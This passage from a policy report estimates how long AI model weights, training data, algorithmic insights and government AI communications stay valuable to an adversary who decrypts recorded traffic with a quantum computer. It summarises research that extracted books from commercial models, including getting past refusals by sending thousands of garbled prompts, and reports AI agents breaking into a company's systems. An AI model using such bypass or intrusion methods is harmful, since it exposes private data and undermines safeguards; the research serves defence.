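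If frontier progress stopped tomorrow, the stolen model would remain useful, but open developers would probably match it within a year or so. Its lead would last until a quantum computer arrives only if progress stalled and open developers also stopped catching up. An international agreement that froze both frontier and open development could cause this, and archived weights would do the most harm in that case.

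#### Models inside long-lived systems

Models in military equipment are the strongest exception to this loss of value. Suppose a navy installs a model in 2027 to identify ships in camera images and keeps it in service for fifteen years. An adversary who decrypts the weights in 2036 can use them to work out which paint pattern makes the system mistake a warship for a ferry, even though newer models are better. It then has six years to use that pattern before the model is retired.

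Such a model needs to stay secret for as long as the equipment is in service. The navy can shorten that period by retraining the model regularly, though the new version will share weaknesses with the old one if it starts from the same base. The navy could also send the file with post-quantum encryption or deliver it on a disk, either of which is easier to arrange for a few known transfers than for everything a developer sends. A commercial model is harder to protect if a contractor adapts it for a weapon years after the developer sent it between data centres, because nobody had reason to treat that transfer as a military secret at the time.

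#### When a few months are decisive

If AI systems speed up AI research, a lead of a few months might become permanent, because the leader's models would help build better ones. The weights would then be worth far more on the day of the theft than the lag suggests, and would lose that value faster. If their value halved every three months, only about a four-thousandth would remain after three years, the earliest that the middle scenario allows any break. An adversary who expected this would put all its effort into stealing the weights immediately and care little about the archive. Epoch AI's index shows no such acceleration so far. The frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024.

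### Why a thief would rather not wait

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a study by the American policy institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including using stolen passwords, exploiting software flaws, bribing or threatening employees, tampering with hardware before delivery, and walking into the building. The study defines five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. It concluded that no developer could reach that level yet, and that doing so would take years and help from governments.

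In the half-life model, an adversary gains much more by trying to steal weights now than by waiting to decrypt intercepted copies. Suppose a break-in has about a one in ten chance of succeeding each year, the same chance the middle scenario gives for breaking the encryption, but the adversary can start now instead of in three years. For weights with a one-year half-life, breaking in yields an expected 13 percent of the original value, against 1.6 percent for waiting. The whole difference comes from the value halving three times during those three years. Even an intruder with a one percent yearly chance of success would do about as well as someone who only waits.

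An intruder can fail or get caught. A developer that discovers a theft can't get the weights back, but it can warn customers and replace the model in systems that an attacker might target. If an attacker decrypted the weights without being detected, the developer wouldn't know to take these steps.

Break-ins are also likely to become cheaper as models get better at hacking. The Next Web reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The incident shows that AI agents can get into a real company's systems. It did not involve weights theft, but a state could direct its agents to steal weights.

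#### Insiders and leaks

An engineer who is allowed to copy model weights as part of the job can steal them without breaking any encryption. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data-centre software while he was setting up a business in China. He took documents rather than weights, which can run to terabytes and are harder to move without setting off an alarm.

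The best-known leak of model weights gives a rare direct measurement of how long a leaked model keeps its lead. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the files publicly. In July 2023, four and a half months later, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, and its largest version scored about 4 points higher on Epoch AI's index than the best of the leaked models. This is only one case, and a fairly easy one because LLaMA was never at the frontier, but it fits the lags measured since.

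#### Distillation

An adversary may not need the weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a rival's model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This can begin the day the rival's model is released, and it requires only accounts, money for the queries and a model to train.

In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation against three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, saying they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Both accusers are competitors with a commercial interest in presenting their rivals as copyists. If true, the accusations would help explain why the open-weight lag is so short, although the three companies also have skilled researchers and publish original work.

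Developers have started to defend against distillation. According to The Decoder, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 cover distillation as well as dangerous topics. Anthropic says all the filters together affect fewer than five percent of sessions, while an outside test found that they affected about eight percent of tasks. If such defences work, they will probably lengthen the open-weight lag, and therefore the half-life of weights.

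Distillation also copies some parts of the value much better than others. The student model learns from the answers it sees, so it can pick up everyday coding skills quickly but learns little about subjects on which the original refuses to answer. The Decoder mentions distillation as a possible reason why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is so far behind on hacking. Nobody has established this, but we would expect it if the student had mostly seen ordinary work. A student model also doesn't give an attacker the exact weights needed to search for weaknesses in a particular deployed system, though attacks found on one model sometimes work on another.

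Distillation is an alternative to stealing weights mainly for an adversary who wants a model's lead over its rivals, and that lead is the part of the weights' value that fades first. An adversary who wants the weights of a model inside a weapon has to break in, recruit someone or wait until it can decrypt a recording of them. A state can keep a recording while it tries the other methods, because storage is so cheap.

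## How long training data and algorithmic insights stay valuable

A frontier model's weights lose most of their value within a couple of years, but some of its training data stays sensitive for a lifetime. Algorithmic insights are more like the weights, because they lose value as other developers learn them.

### Which training data stays sensitive

Public web text and published books, including licensed ones, have no secrecy lifetime, because an adversary can download the same pages and buy the same books. Copyright can last until 70 years after the author's death, but it restricts copying and doesn't make the text secret.

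Expert demonstrations are worked answers that paid specialists write for a model to imitate. Training environments are practice tasks with automatic grading, such as a faulty program and a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. Both lose value as developers change how they train and as models improve, since a task that every model can solve teaches nothing. Nobody seems to have measured this decline. A half-life of two years is a reasonable guess, though anything from one to four would be defensible. A few demonstrations stay sensitive much longer because of their subject. If a biologist writes out a dangerous procedure so that a model can learn to refuse it, the text stays dangerous however developers train later models.

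The law sets how long some personal data must be protected. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, protects an identifiable medical record until fifty years after the patient's death. If a patient is thirty now and lives to eighty, that protection lasts until 2126. The EU's data-protection regulation covers only living people, though member states can add rules for the dead. The US government keeps individual census returns closed for 72 years.

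No comparable period exists for conversations with an AI service. People tell these services about the same illnesses, as well as their debts and affairs, but HIPAA usually doesn't apply to the companies that run them. Even if a company deletes a conversation after a month, an adversary who recorded it still has a copy.

Licensed corporate data is usually a trade secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the legal conditions: the information must not be generally known, it must be valuable for that reason, and its owner must take reasonable precautions. Trade secret protection has no fixed term. A price list may be out of date within a year, while a manufacturer's process data can be useful for as long as the factory runs.

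The table gives a rough half-life for each kind of data. It also shows what share of the data's value would remain at decryption, according to the half-life model, in each of the three scenarios for the collapse of public-key encryption.

| Training data | Half-life | Early break | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text, published books | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expert demonstrations, training environments | 2 years | 42% | 8% | 0.5% |
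| Licensed corporate data | 10 years | 78% | 48% | 25% |
| Personal conversations, health records | 30 years | 92% | 76% | 60% |

### Getting the data back out of a model

An adversary who failed to intercept training data on its way to the developer may still recover some of it from the model's weights. Training makes a model assign a higher probability to each next word in its training text. Some passages, especially those that occur many times, become so probable that the model can reproduce them word for word. This is called memorisation, and prompting a model until it reproduces such text is called extraction.

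*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces the research back to experiments that extracted hundreds of exact passages of training text, some of them private, from early language models. In 2023 another team told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, and it eventually began to output training text. The longest passage was about 4,000 characters.

More recent experiments have recovered whole books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book and told it to continue the text exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team sent those two up to 10,000 randomly garbled versions of the instruction until one worked. If the reply was close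 enough to the real text, they kept asking the model to continue, without showing it any more of the book. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

Their results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

| Model | Garbled versions needed | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | $2.44 |
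| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Claude returned more than 94 percent of four books, including *1984*. Most of the experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less, and extraction of one romance novel, *The Duchess War*, failed at the first step with every model. Extraction also failed at that step for a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training had ended, which the team included as a check. The team had mostly picked books that an open model was known to have memorised heavily, so the high figures apply to famous, much-copied text.

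Someone who has decrypted the weights can extract training data more easily, because the developer's filters are gone and retraining is possible. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) compares Llama 3.1-405B before and after Meta trained it to behave as an assistant. That training almost stopped the model from reciting books. Further training on Haruki Murakami's novels brought most of the recitation back, and in the paper's wider tests, such training also led to recitation of books by authors who were not in the new training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) calls it "very plausible" that the same method would reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorisation in frontier models.

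#### How much does not come out

Most training text has never been recovered this way. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages it had trained on. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 50 exactly in 0.74 percent of cases. For passages written after its training ended, the figure was 0.04 percent. A more sensitive test, based on the probabilities the model assigns to each passage, found signs of memorisation in about 3 percent of the training passages.

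Even memorised text can be hard to extract. Llama 3.1 70B gives 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than it gives to any comparable passage in a newer book by the same author, which is good evidence that it memorised that much. But only 12.3 percent would reliably appear within 100,000 attempts. The remaining memorised text is still of some use to a thief who has the weights and already suspects that a particular document was in the training data, because the thief can compare the probability of its text with that of similar documents.

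Models can be much more likely to reproduce text that was repeated in their training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) finds that models reproduced a passage in at most 1 percent of attempts if it appeared only once in their training data. For passages that appeared ten or more times, the rate was 45 to 48.5 percent in two models, though that rests on only 26 passages, and 2.8 percent in a third. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training sequences. File size also limits how much a model can memorise, since sixty terabytes of text, even compressed to a tenth of its size, would not fit into two terabytes of weights.

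#### Medical records and expert answers

A small percentage can still include a lot of private material. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained an open model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 American patients, then had it write new notes about some of them. Given only public facts such as age and occupation, the model revealed diagnoses little better than chance. Given what an appointment reminder contains (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and clinic), it copied text from that patient's records into 96 percent of its notes. When these notes recorded that the patient had HIV, bipolar disorder or a past abortion, they were right at least 98 percent of the time, in test groups where this was true of about half the patients.

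This was close to a worst case. The records still contained names, the model went through them three times, and every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis. Over a third of the copied text was boilerplate, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. But a hospital that trains its own model might well do something similar. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 10,000 hospital records and recovered 3,192 pieces of protected health information. It also found that up to 87 percent of what a model had memorised from medical texts survived later training on other tasks, so further training doesn't reliably erase it.

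Expert demonstrations can also be extracted from a model. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2 with only the markers that open a user's turn, and it wrote out questions and answers very close to those it had trained on. A base model they trained on about 930,000 of these did about as well on most tests as one trained on the original 939,000 examples, though it was clearly worse at following instructions. Commercial services don't let users control those markers, but anyone with the weights can.

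Old weights can therefore expose private data long after the model is no longer worth stealing. Suppose a developer trains a model on ten million private conversations and an adversary can extract 1 percent of them from the weights. In the middle scenario, the expected loss is 0.8 percent of the conversations' original value, compared with 76 percent if the adversary had recorded the conversations directly. But 1 percent is still 100,000 conversations, and a weights transfer is far easier to find in an archive than ten million scattered sessions. Removing names and repeated passages from the conversations before training would reduce the risk to the people in them.

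### Why insights are easy to take

An insight may fit in a single message, and staff often send it many times as they discuss it, review the code and report the results, so an attacker needs to record only one of those exchanges. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion to its study of weights, lists 44 ways to steal an insight. RAND notes that a company can keep its weights in one guarded place, whereas its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites no known, publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it mentions an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

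An algorithmic insight is valuable because it multiplies what computers can do. If it cuts the computing needed for a given result by a fraction s, the same computers can do 1/(1 − s) times as much. A 30 percent saving is like having 43 percent more computers. Two independent 30 percent savings multiply, which is like having about twice as many.

Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the computing needed sixfold every year. At that rate, a 30 percent saving equals about ten weeks of the whole field's progress. That lead is useful to a company racing to release a model, but it is short compared with the wait for a code-breaking machine.

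### How long others take to find out

The best-known recent case is the training method behind OpenAI's o1, the first widely used model to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 without publishing the method. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, along with a paper on how to train such a model.

For harvested messages, the secrecy period starts when a researcher first writes the idea down. In November 2023, press reports described a secret OpenAI project called Q*, which later reporting linked to o1. Counting from then, the secret lasted at least fourteen months. The rediscovery may not have been fully independent. OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of distilling its models, and every competitor could see from the release of o1 that the approach worked, which may have been the most useful part of the secret. Outsiders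 also cannot confirm that the two methods are the same.

GPT-4's architecture appears to have leaked within a year of the model's training. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, and in July 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published what it said was the design, which OpenAI has never confirmed.

Cryptography has older, better-documented cases. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, secretly discovered the method now known as RSA in 1973 and key exchange in 1974, and academics published the same ideas a few years later. IBM's researchers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, by 1974 and kept it secret until others published it in 1990.

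| Insight | Known inside by | Known outside by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning method behind o1 | November 2023 | January 2025 | At least 14 months |
| GPT-4's architecture | August 2022 | July 2023 | At least 11 months |
| Key exchange | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |

AI has far more researchers than cryptography had in the 1970s, so the AI cases are the better guide. But the sample is biased towards insights that stayed secret only briefly, because nobody outside a company can list the ones that are still secret.

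*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observed that, as leading developers stopped publishing details, their efficiency gains spread mainly through employees who changed jobs. Employers seem to think delaying this by about a year is worth paying for. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some British staff to non-compete terms of up to twelve months, though British courts rarely enforce much longer terms.

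A fair estimate is that half of a company's insights reach an adversary by other routes within a year. Insights also become obsolete, since a trick for stabilising one kind of model may not work on its successor. If obsolescence alone would halve their value every four years, the combined rate is 1/1 + 1/4 = 1.25 halvings per year, or a half-life of about ten months. The plausible range is six months to two years. If developers continue to publish less, the half-life will move towards the upper end. If a rival rediscovers an insight but keeps it secret, the stolen copy remains just as useful to a foreign state.

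#### A worked example

Suppose a foreign state records a message describing an insight that saves 30 percent of training compute. If the state spends $1 billion a year on training, the message is worth $300 million a year to it for as long as it can't learn the insight any other way. If someone publishes the insight after one year, reading the message on the first day saves the state $300 million, reading it after nine months saves $75 million, and reading it after three years saves nothing.

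If the insight has a ten-month half-life instead of expiring on a fixed date, it stays both exclusive and useful for fourteen months on average, so the message is worth about $350 million on the day someone sends it. In the early scenario, 22 percent of that value remains, or nearly $80 million. In the middle scenario, 0.8 percent remains, or just under $3 million, and in the late scenario almost nothing does. Three million dollars would still cover the cost of storage many times over, but the state would first have to find the right message.

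### Do insights matter more than weights?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness* that AI companies must protect their algorithmic secrets "starting yesterday", while protecting weights matters most as AI approaches human-level ability. The usual argument for putting insights first is that stolen weights give the thief one model that will soon be out of date, while a stolen insight improves every model the thief trains afterwards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that security for insights is probably more neglected than security for weights.

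Others think insights spread too quickly to protect. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, makes the weaker point that people "move between companies all the time, bringing secrets with them". He also warns that dividing knowledge among separate teams leaves fewer people looking at each problem, which could slow research.

Aschenbrenner's argument is the stronger one for a thief who can use the insight this year. The 30 percent saving applies to the next two training runs, and some of the people who might carry the secret out have not yet left. The argument is much weaker for an adversary who must wait for a quantum computer, because by then the rest of the field will probably be using the same insight or something better. In the middle scenario, insights keep 0.8 percent of their value and weights keep 1.8 percent, but the half-lives are too rough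 for this small difference to mean much.

A few insights stay valuable much longer than average. If one in twenty has a half-life of five years instead of ten months, those insights account for about two thirds of the value left in the middle scenario. An adversary with an old archive would therefore gain the most by looking for the kinds of knowledge that don't spread.

### What rivals may not rediscover

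One kind of insight that may stay valuable is a research direction nobody has tried. A researcher might write in a 2027 memo that a method looks promising but needs ten times more computing than the company can spare. With no result to publish and no product for rivals to study, the idea may never leave that memo. By the time an adversary decrypts it in 2036, the computing could be affordable. Most untested ideas are wrong, though, and the adversary would have to pay for experiments to find out which ones.

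Negative results also spread slowly. A company whose $20 million training run fails has little reason to announce it, and its competitors may each spend a similar sum to learn the same lesson. A record of the failure stays valuable until researchers lose interest in the approach. It can also mislead, because a method that failed on a small model in 2027 might work on a large one in 2035.

Records of a company's security design can be worth more than training data or algorithmic insights, because they help an adversary steal current secrets. Engineers' messages may reveal which machines hold the weights, who can unlock them and what sets off an alarm. A company can change passwords in a day, but a data centre's layout may stay the same for fifteen years. With a half-life of five years, such records keep 28 percent of their value in the middle scenario, about 35 times the share that a typical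 training recipe keeps. Compartmentalisation, which RAND treats as the central principle for protecting insights, is especially useful for these records. If each engineer knows only one part of the design, an adversary who decrypts one engineer's messages learns only that part.

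## Why government communications about AI stay sensitive longest

A training recipe loses value as rivals work it out for themselves. Much of what governments write about AI doesn't lose sensitivity this way, because a rival's progress can't make an informant's name or a minister's private opinion of an ally obsolete. Governments also publish rules on how long they keep secrets, which provide a starting point for estimating x, the secrecy lifetime.

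### How long the law keeps a secret

The main US rule on classification, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), requires the official who classifies a document to set a date or event that ends its secrecy. An official who can't name one normally sets ten years, or up to 25 if the material needs longer protection. The classification level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) reflects how much damage a leak would do and doesn't determine how long the document stays secret.

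After 25 years, records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically, even if nobody has reviewed them. Agencies can keep some information classified for longer, but the exceptions narrow at each later step.

| Age of the record | What can stay classified for longer | Date for a message written in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Anything an official judged to need up to 25 years | 2036 |
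| 25 years | Nine categories, including intelligence sources, codes, help with weapons of mass destruction, and serious harm to foreign relations | End of 2051 |
| 50 years | Human sources, key designs of weapons of mass destruction, and other information in "extraordinary cases" | End of 2076 |
| 75 years | Only what an interagency panel approves | End of 2101 |

The middle scenario for the collapse of public-key encryption reaches even odds in 2036, just as the shortest of these periods runs out.

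The order is still in force. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the US government, describes it as the governing text, and ISOO's index of notices listed no replacement as of late November. In August, ISOO (2026) published the list of agencies with approved exemptions. Only six bodies can keep anything classified past 75 years, among them the CIA, the NSA and the US Mint. The Commerce Department, which houses the model-testing centre CAISI and runs the export controls on chips, isn't on the list, so it can't withhold its own information after 25 years, though it can refer another agency's information to that agency.

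Britain's Public Records Act governs when files are transferred rather than when their classification ends. Departments must hand the records they have selected for preservation to the National Archives by the time those records are 20 years old. Departments can get permission to keep sensitive files for longer, and the intelligence agencies have a standing permission.

These periods are a poor measure of how long a document stays useful to a foreign intelligence service, because many are too long. ISOO's director writes of secrets that the government "has endeavored to keep too long", and the appeals panel has more than 1,200 cases waiting, over half of them because an agency missed a deadline. Under Obama's order, a leak doesn't end a document's classification, so a document can stay classified even after foreign rivals have read it.

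In other cases the law does not protect information an adversary would want. The order forbids officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment. A negotiator's email calling an allied minister a fool may therefore be sent like any other, although a foreign intelligence service could use it for as long as either of them holds office.

### Venona

The best historical evidence on how long intercepted messages stay useful comes from Venona, an American programme that read Soviet telegrams years after their interception. According to the NSA's *Venona Story*, the US Army had collected encrypted Soviet diplomatic traffic since 1939 but did not study it until 1 February 1943, when Gene Grabeel began work. The telegrams turned out to come from trade officials, diplomats and three intelligence services, including the KGB.

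The KGB encrypted each message twice. A codebook turned words and phrases into numbers, and a clerk then added random numbers from a one-time pad that only the sender and receiver had copies of. If nobody uses a page of the pad more than once, no computer can break the message, not even a quantum computer. But the Soviet plant that made the pads produced about 35,000 duplicate pages, according to the NSA's *VENONA An Overview*. Hatch's *Venona* (2022) suggests that the pressure of the German advance on Moscow was probably to blame and notes that the Soviets distributed the duplicates so that their own users wouldn't notice.

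For example, suppose two messages contain the code numbers 3817 and 5204, and the clerks add the same pad number, 6459, to both. Adding digit by digit without carrying gives 9266 and 1653. An eavesdropper who subtracts the second from the first, digit by digit without borrowing, gets 8613, which is also the difference between the two original code numbers. The pad has cancelled out, so the eavesdropper only has to solve the much weaker codebook.

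Richard Hallock found the first signs of reuse in the trade messages in October 1943, and Cecil Phillips and his colleagues broke into the KGB's cipher a year later. Meredith Gardner then reconstructed a codebook that no American had seen. In December 1946 he read a two-year-old message that listed the leading scientists on the atomic bomb project. Over the next few years the decryptions helped the FBI identify the physicist Klaus Fuchs and the engineer Julius Rosenberg as Soviet agents.

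The Americans eventually translated about 3,000 messages, but the share they could read depended on how many duplicate pages the Soviets had used.

| Messages | Share read |
|---|---|
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1942 | 1.8% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1943 | 15% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1944 | 49% |
| KGB, Washington to Moscow, 1945 | 1.5% |
| Naval intelligence, between Washington and Moscow, 1943 | About 50% |

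Even a very small share could be enough. The 1.5 percent from Washington was only 36 messages, but six of them concerned Donald Maclean, a British diplomat and Soviet spy, and Venona ended his usefulness to the KGB.

The work went on for 37 years. The KGB's older codebook was not broken until 1953, and British analysts first broke into the naval intelligence messages in 1957. In the final phase, from 1978, the NSA translated 39 messages for the first time, more than thirty years after the Soviets sent them. NSA historians call some of these "quite significant", though mainly for research into old espionage cases. The programme closed on 1 October 1980 because the material was old, investigations had become difficult, and analysts had worked through the most important messages.

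Some of the secrets had expired by the time anyone read them. Soviet naval intelligence landed an agent with the cover name SALLY in San Francisco in 1943. She left the United States suddenly in 1956, the year before the British breakthrough, so analysts could still learn from her messages what she had done, but too late to catch her. The trade and consular telegrams had no intelligence value by then, though codebreakers needed the trade ones to break the rest.

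The KGB learned early about Venona, the US project to decrypt intercepted Soviet messages, and later had an agent, Bill Weisband, in the building where the analysts worked. This did little to protect the messages already collected because, as the NSA's history puts it, the Soviets couldn't "get the messages back". An AI developer or a ministry that discovers a tap on its line will likewise be unable to retrieve the traffic already recorded.

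The Americans also kept their own success secret. Robert Louis Benson, who wrote the NSA's internal history of Venona, proposed writing it in about 1981, and Benson (1995) recalls that the head of the responsible unit thought the matter too sensitive. The public first saw the translations in July 1995, about fifty years after the Soviets sent the messages.

Venona depended on a human error, and messages encrypted with pages that the Soviets used only once are still unreadable. An adversary who could break public-key cryptography wouldn't need such an error, and could decrypt in full any recorded session that relied on the broken method. Venona's percentages therefore don't help predict how much of an archive a quantum computer could open. Its timescale is more useful, because it shows which kinds of message were still worth reading after ten, twenty or thirty years.

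### Lifetimes of AI-related government secrets

The time of a meeting is no longer sensitive the day after. The details of a software flaw that officials report to its maker usually stop being sensitive almost as quickly. In 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day of the report. The order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 may lead to more such reports. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), it includes a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity.

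A flaw that a government keeps for its own use lasts much longer. A 2017 RAND study of more than 200 such flaws found that they lasted 6.9 years on average. AI models now find flaws much faster than people did then, so a half-life of three years seems more realistic today. A flaw in equipment that nobody can update, such as an industrial controller, lasts as long as the equipment.

Intelligence on a rival's computing capacity can stay sensitive after its contents are out of date, because it can reveal how they were obtained. A count of the chips in a foreign data centre is obsolete within a year or two, when the owner installs the next generation. But if the report gives a figure that only four people at the site could have known, it may identify the informant, who would be in danger for life. In some countries, the informant's children would be in danger too. A technical method, such as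 a tap on a supplier's network, stays sensitive until the target closes it, which could happen next month or in twenty years.

Negotiating positions become less sensitive in a similar way. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris. Before the summit, knowing which wording either government would accept would have been valuable to a rival. Afterwards, the refusal was public and the fallback positions mattered only as a guide to the next negotiation. A half-life of two years fits a position on a particular text. Candid assessments of other governments and their leaders stay sensitive much longer, because officials who are junior today may be ministers in 2045.

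Confidential reports from AI companies to governments often concern models that are about to come out. The June order asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain new models up to 30 days before other partners, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A model's existence and performance therefore need to stay secret for only about a month. Reports on security failures need to stay secret longer. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it exempts those reports from public-records requests. An account of how an intruder reached the model weights should have the same five-year half-life as a company's own security records.

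Officials' prompts to AI services are a newer kind of record. In guidance from March, ISOO (2026) prohibits officials from entering classified or controlled information into AI systems connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control. If they obey, most of their prompts reveal little. But a year of one trade official's questions about a particular chip factory could show what the ministry was planning, even if each question was harmless. The classification order addresses this problem by allowing officials to classify a collection of unclassified items that together reveal something new. A ministry's plan for a factory usually becomes public or is abandoned within a couple of years.

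#### Results of weapons-related tests

Governments and companies test whether AI models can help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons on a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations. The results of such tests contain two very different kinds of information.

A score shows how capable a particular model was on a particular date and becomes outdated with the model, so a one-year half-life is about right. But a transcript may contain the model's answers, including a working method, and the relevant chemistry or biology will be the same in fifty years. The order reflects this by letting agencies withhold key designs of weapons of mass destruction past the 50-year limit. Nuclear weapon designs are also covered by the Atomic Energy Act, which sets no expiry date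 for their secrecy.

If the transcript accounts for only a tenth of a test report's value when it is sent, then in the middle scenario the report still has about 10 percent of its original value when an adversary decrypts it. Roughly six sevenths of that remaining value comes from the transcript. A report sent without the transcript would keep less than 2 percent of its original value. Test results are therefore much safer to send if the transcripts stay where the testers produced them.

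The first state with a code-breaking machine will probably have its own weapons experts, so it may gain little from a weapons method that an AI model once described. The greater danger is to everyone else, if the decrypted text reaches someone without that expertise through a leak, a sale or a cheaper machine later on. A half-life doesn't show how valuable a secret was to begin with, because it measures only how fast the secret loses value.

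The half-lives in the table are judgements, and the last three columns show how much of each secret's value would be left at decryption.

| Content | Half-life | Early break | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting times, flaws that the maker quickly patches | 3 months | 8% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Figures on a rival's computing capacity, test scores | 1 year | 27% | 1.6% | Under 0.01% |
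| Positions on a particular agreement, patterns in officials' prompts | 2 years | 42% | 8% | 0.5% |
| Flaws that a government keeps for its own use | 3 years | 52% | 15% | 2% |
| Company reports on security failures | 5 years | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| Candid assessments of governments and leaders | 20 years | 88% | 67% | 47% |
| Identity of a human source | 30 years | 92% | 76% | 60% |
| Working method for a weapon | 50 years | 95% | 84% | 73% |

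Earlier examples gave diplomatic messages a half-life of thirty years. That fits the few that would expose a source, but most messages belong in the upper half of this table. However, one document often contains several of these items. When a document draws on several classified sources, the classification order gives it the longest of their periods, and the same rule makes sense for choosing x.

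### Dull traffic and protected networks

Most government traffic about AI is surely routine, so an adversary with a slow machine could spend years decrypting messages of no value. This helps protect the sensitive messages as long as each key takes a month to break. The protection weakens as machines get faster, because the adversary can decrypt more messages and have a language model pick out the interesting ones for very little money. Venona's analysts had to work through thousands of telegrams by hand, and they still identified the Soviet spy Donald Maclean.

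A stronger objection is that the most sensitive messages may never have used a vulnerable key exchange. Governments can deliver symmetric keys to their classified networks by courier or on a physical device, which leaves no key exchange to record. Outsiders can't tell how common this is, but it isn't universal. The NSA's Firefly protocol, which American secure telephones began using in the 1980s, is a public-key method. The NSA also told operators of national security systems this December to move to post-quantum methods immediately, which suggests that some of those systems still use vulnerable ones.

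If the objection is right about most classified traffic, the names of informants are protected, but other long-lived secrets are still exposed. AI policy involves many offices and companies outside the intelligence world. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, has fifteen addressees, including the director of the government's personnel office. A company's test transcripts normally count as classified only if the government owns or controls them, or if someone produced them for the government. Until then, a company may send a dangerous method between its own offices over the same kind of connection it uses for routine documents.

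## Why forged signatures are a threat only once a quantum computer is running

An adversary who can work out a private key can also forge digital signatures. Computers use signatures to decide which software to install, which chips may receive a decryption key and whether they have reached the right server. Unlike decryption, forgery gives an adversary no reason to record anything today, so the deadline for preventing it is when a quantum computer starts running.

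### How a forgery works

A signer first runs a file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called its hash. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash. For the hash functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, even using a quantum computer.

Suppose the hash is 948 and the signer uses the textbook RSA key from earlier. The public part of the key is the exponent 17 and the number 2,773, which is the product of 47 and 59. The private part is the exponent 157. The signer raises 948 to the power 157, divides by 2,773 and attaches the remainder, 920, to the file as its signature. A verifier raises 920 to the power 17, divides by 2,773 and gets a remainder of 948, which matches the hash of the file it received.

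A forger starts with only the public key, 2,773 and 17. A quantum computer factors 2,773 into 47 and 59. The forger multiplies 46 by 58 to get 2,668, then finds the private exponent, 157, which leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 17 and divided by 2,668. The forger can now sign any file, and no test can distinguish the result from the owner's signature. With an elliptic-curve key, Shor's algorithm finds a discrete logarithm instead of two factors, but the forgery otherwise works the same way.

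The forger then needs a live verifier, meaning a machine that still accepts the old key.

| What the forger signs | Whose key it computes | Live verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software update with a back door | The software maker's | The device that downloads the update | The device runs the forger's code |
| A chip attestation | The chip maker's | The server that releases the key to the weights | The forger receives that key |
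| A server certificate | A certificate authority's | A browser or file-transfer program | The program connects to the forger's server |

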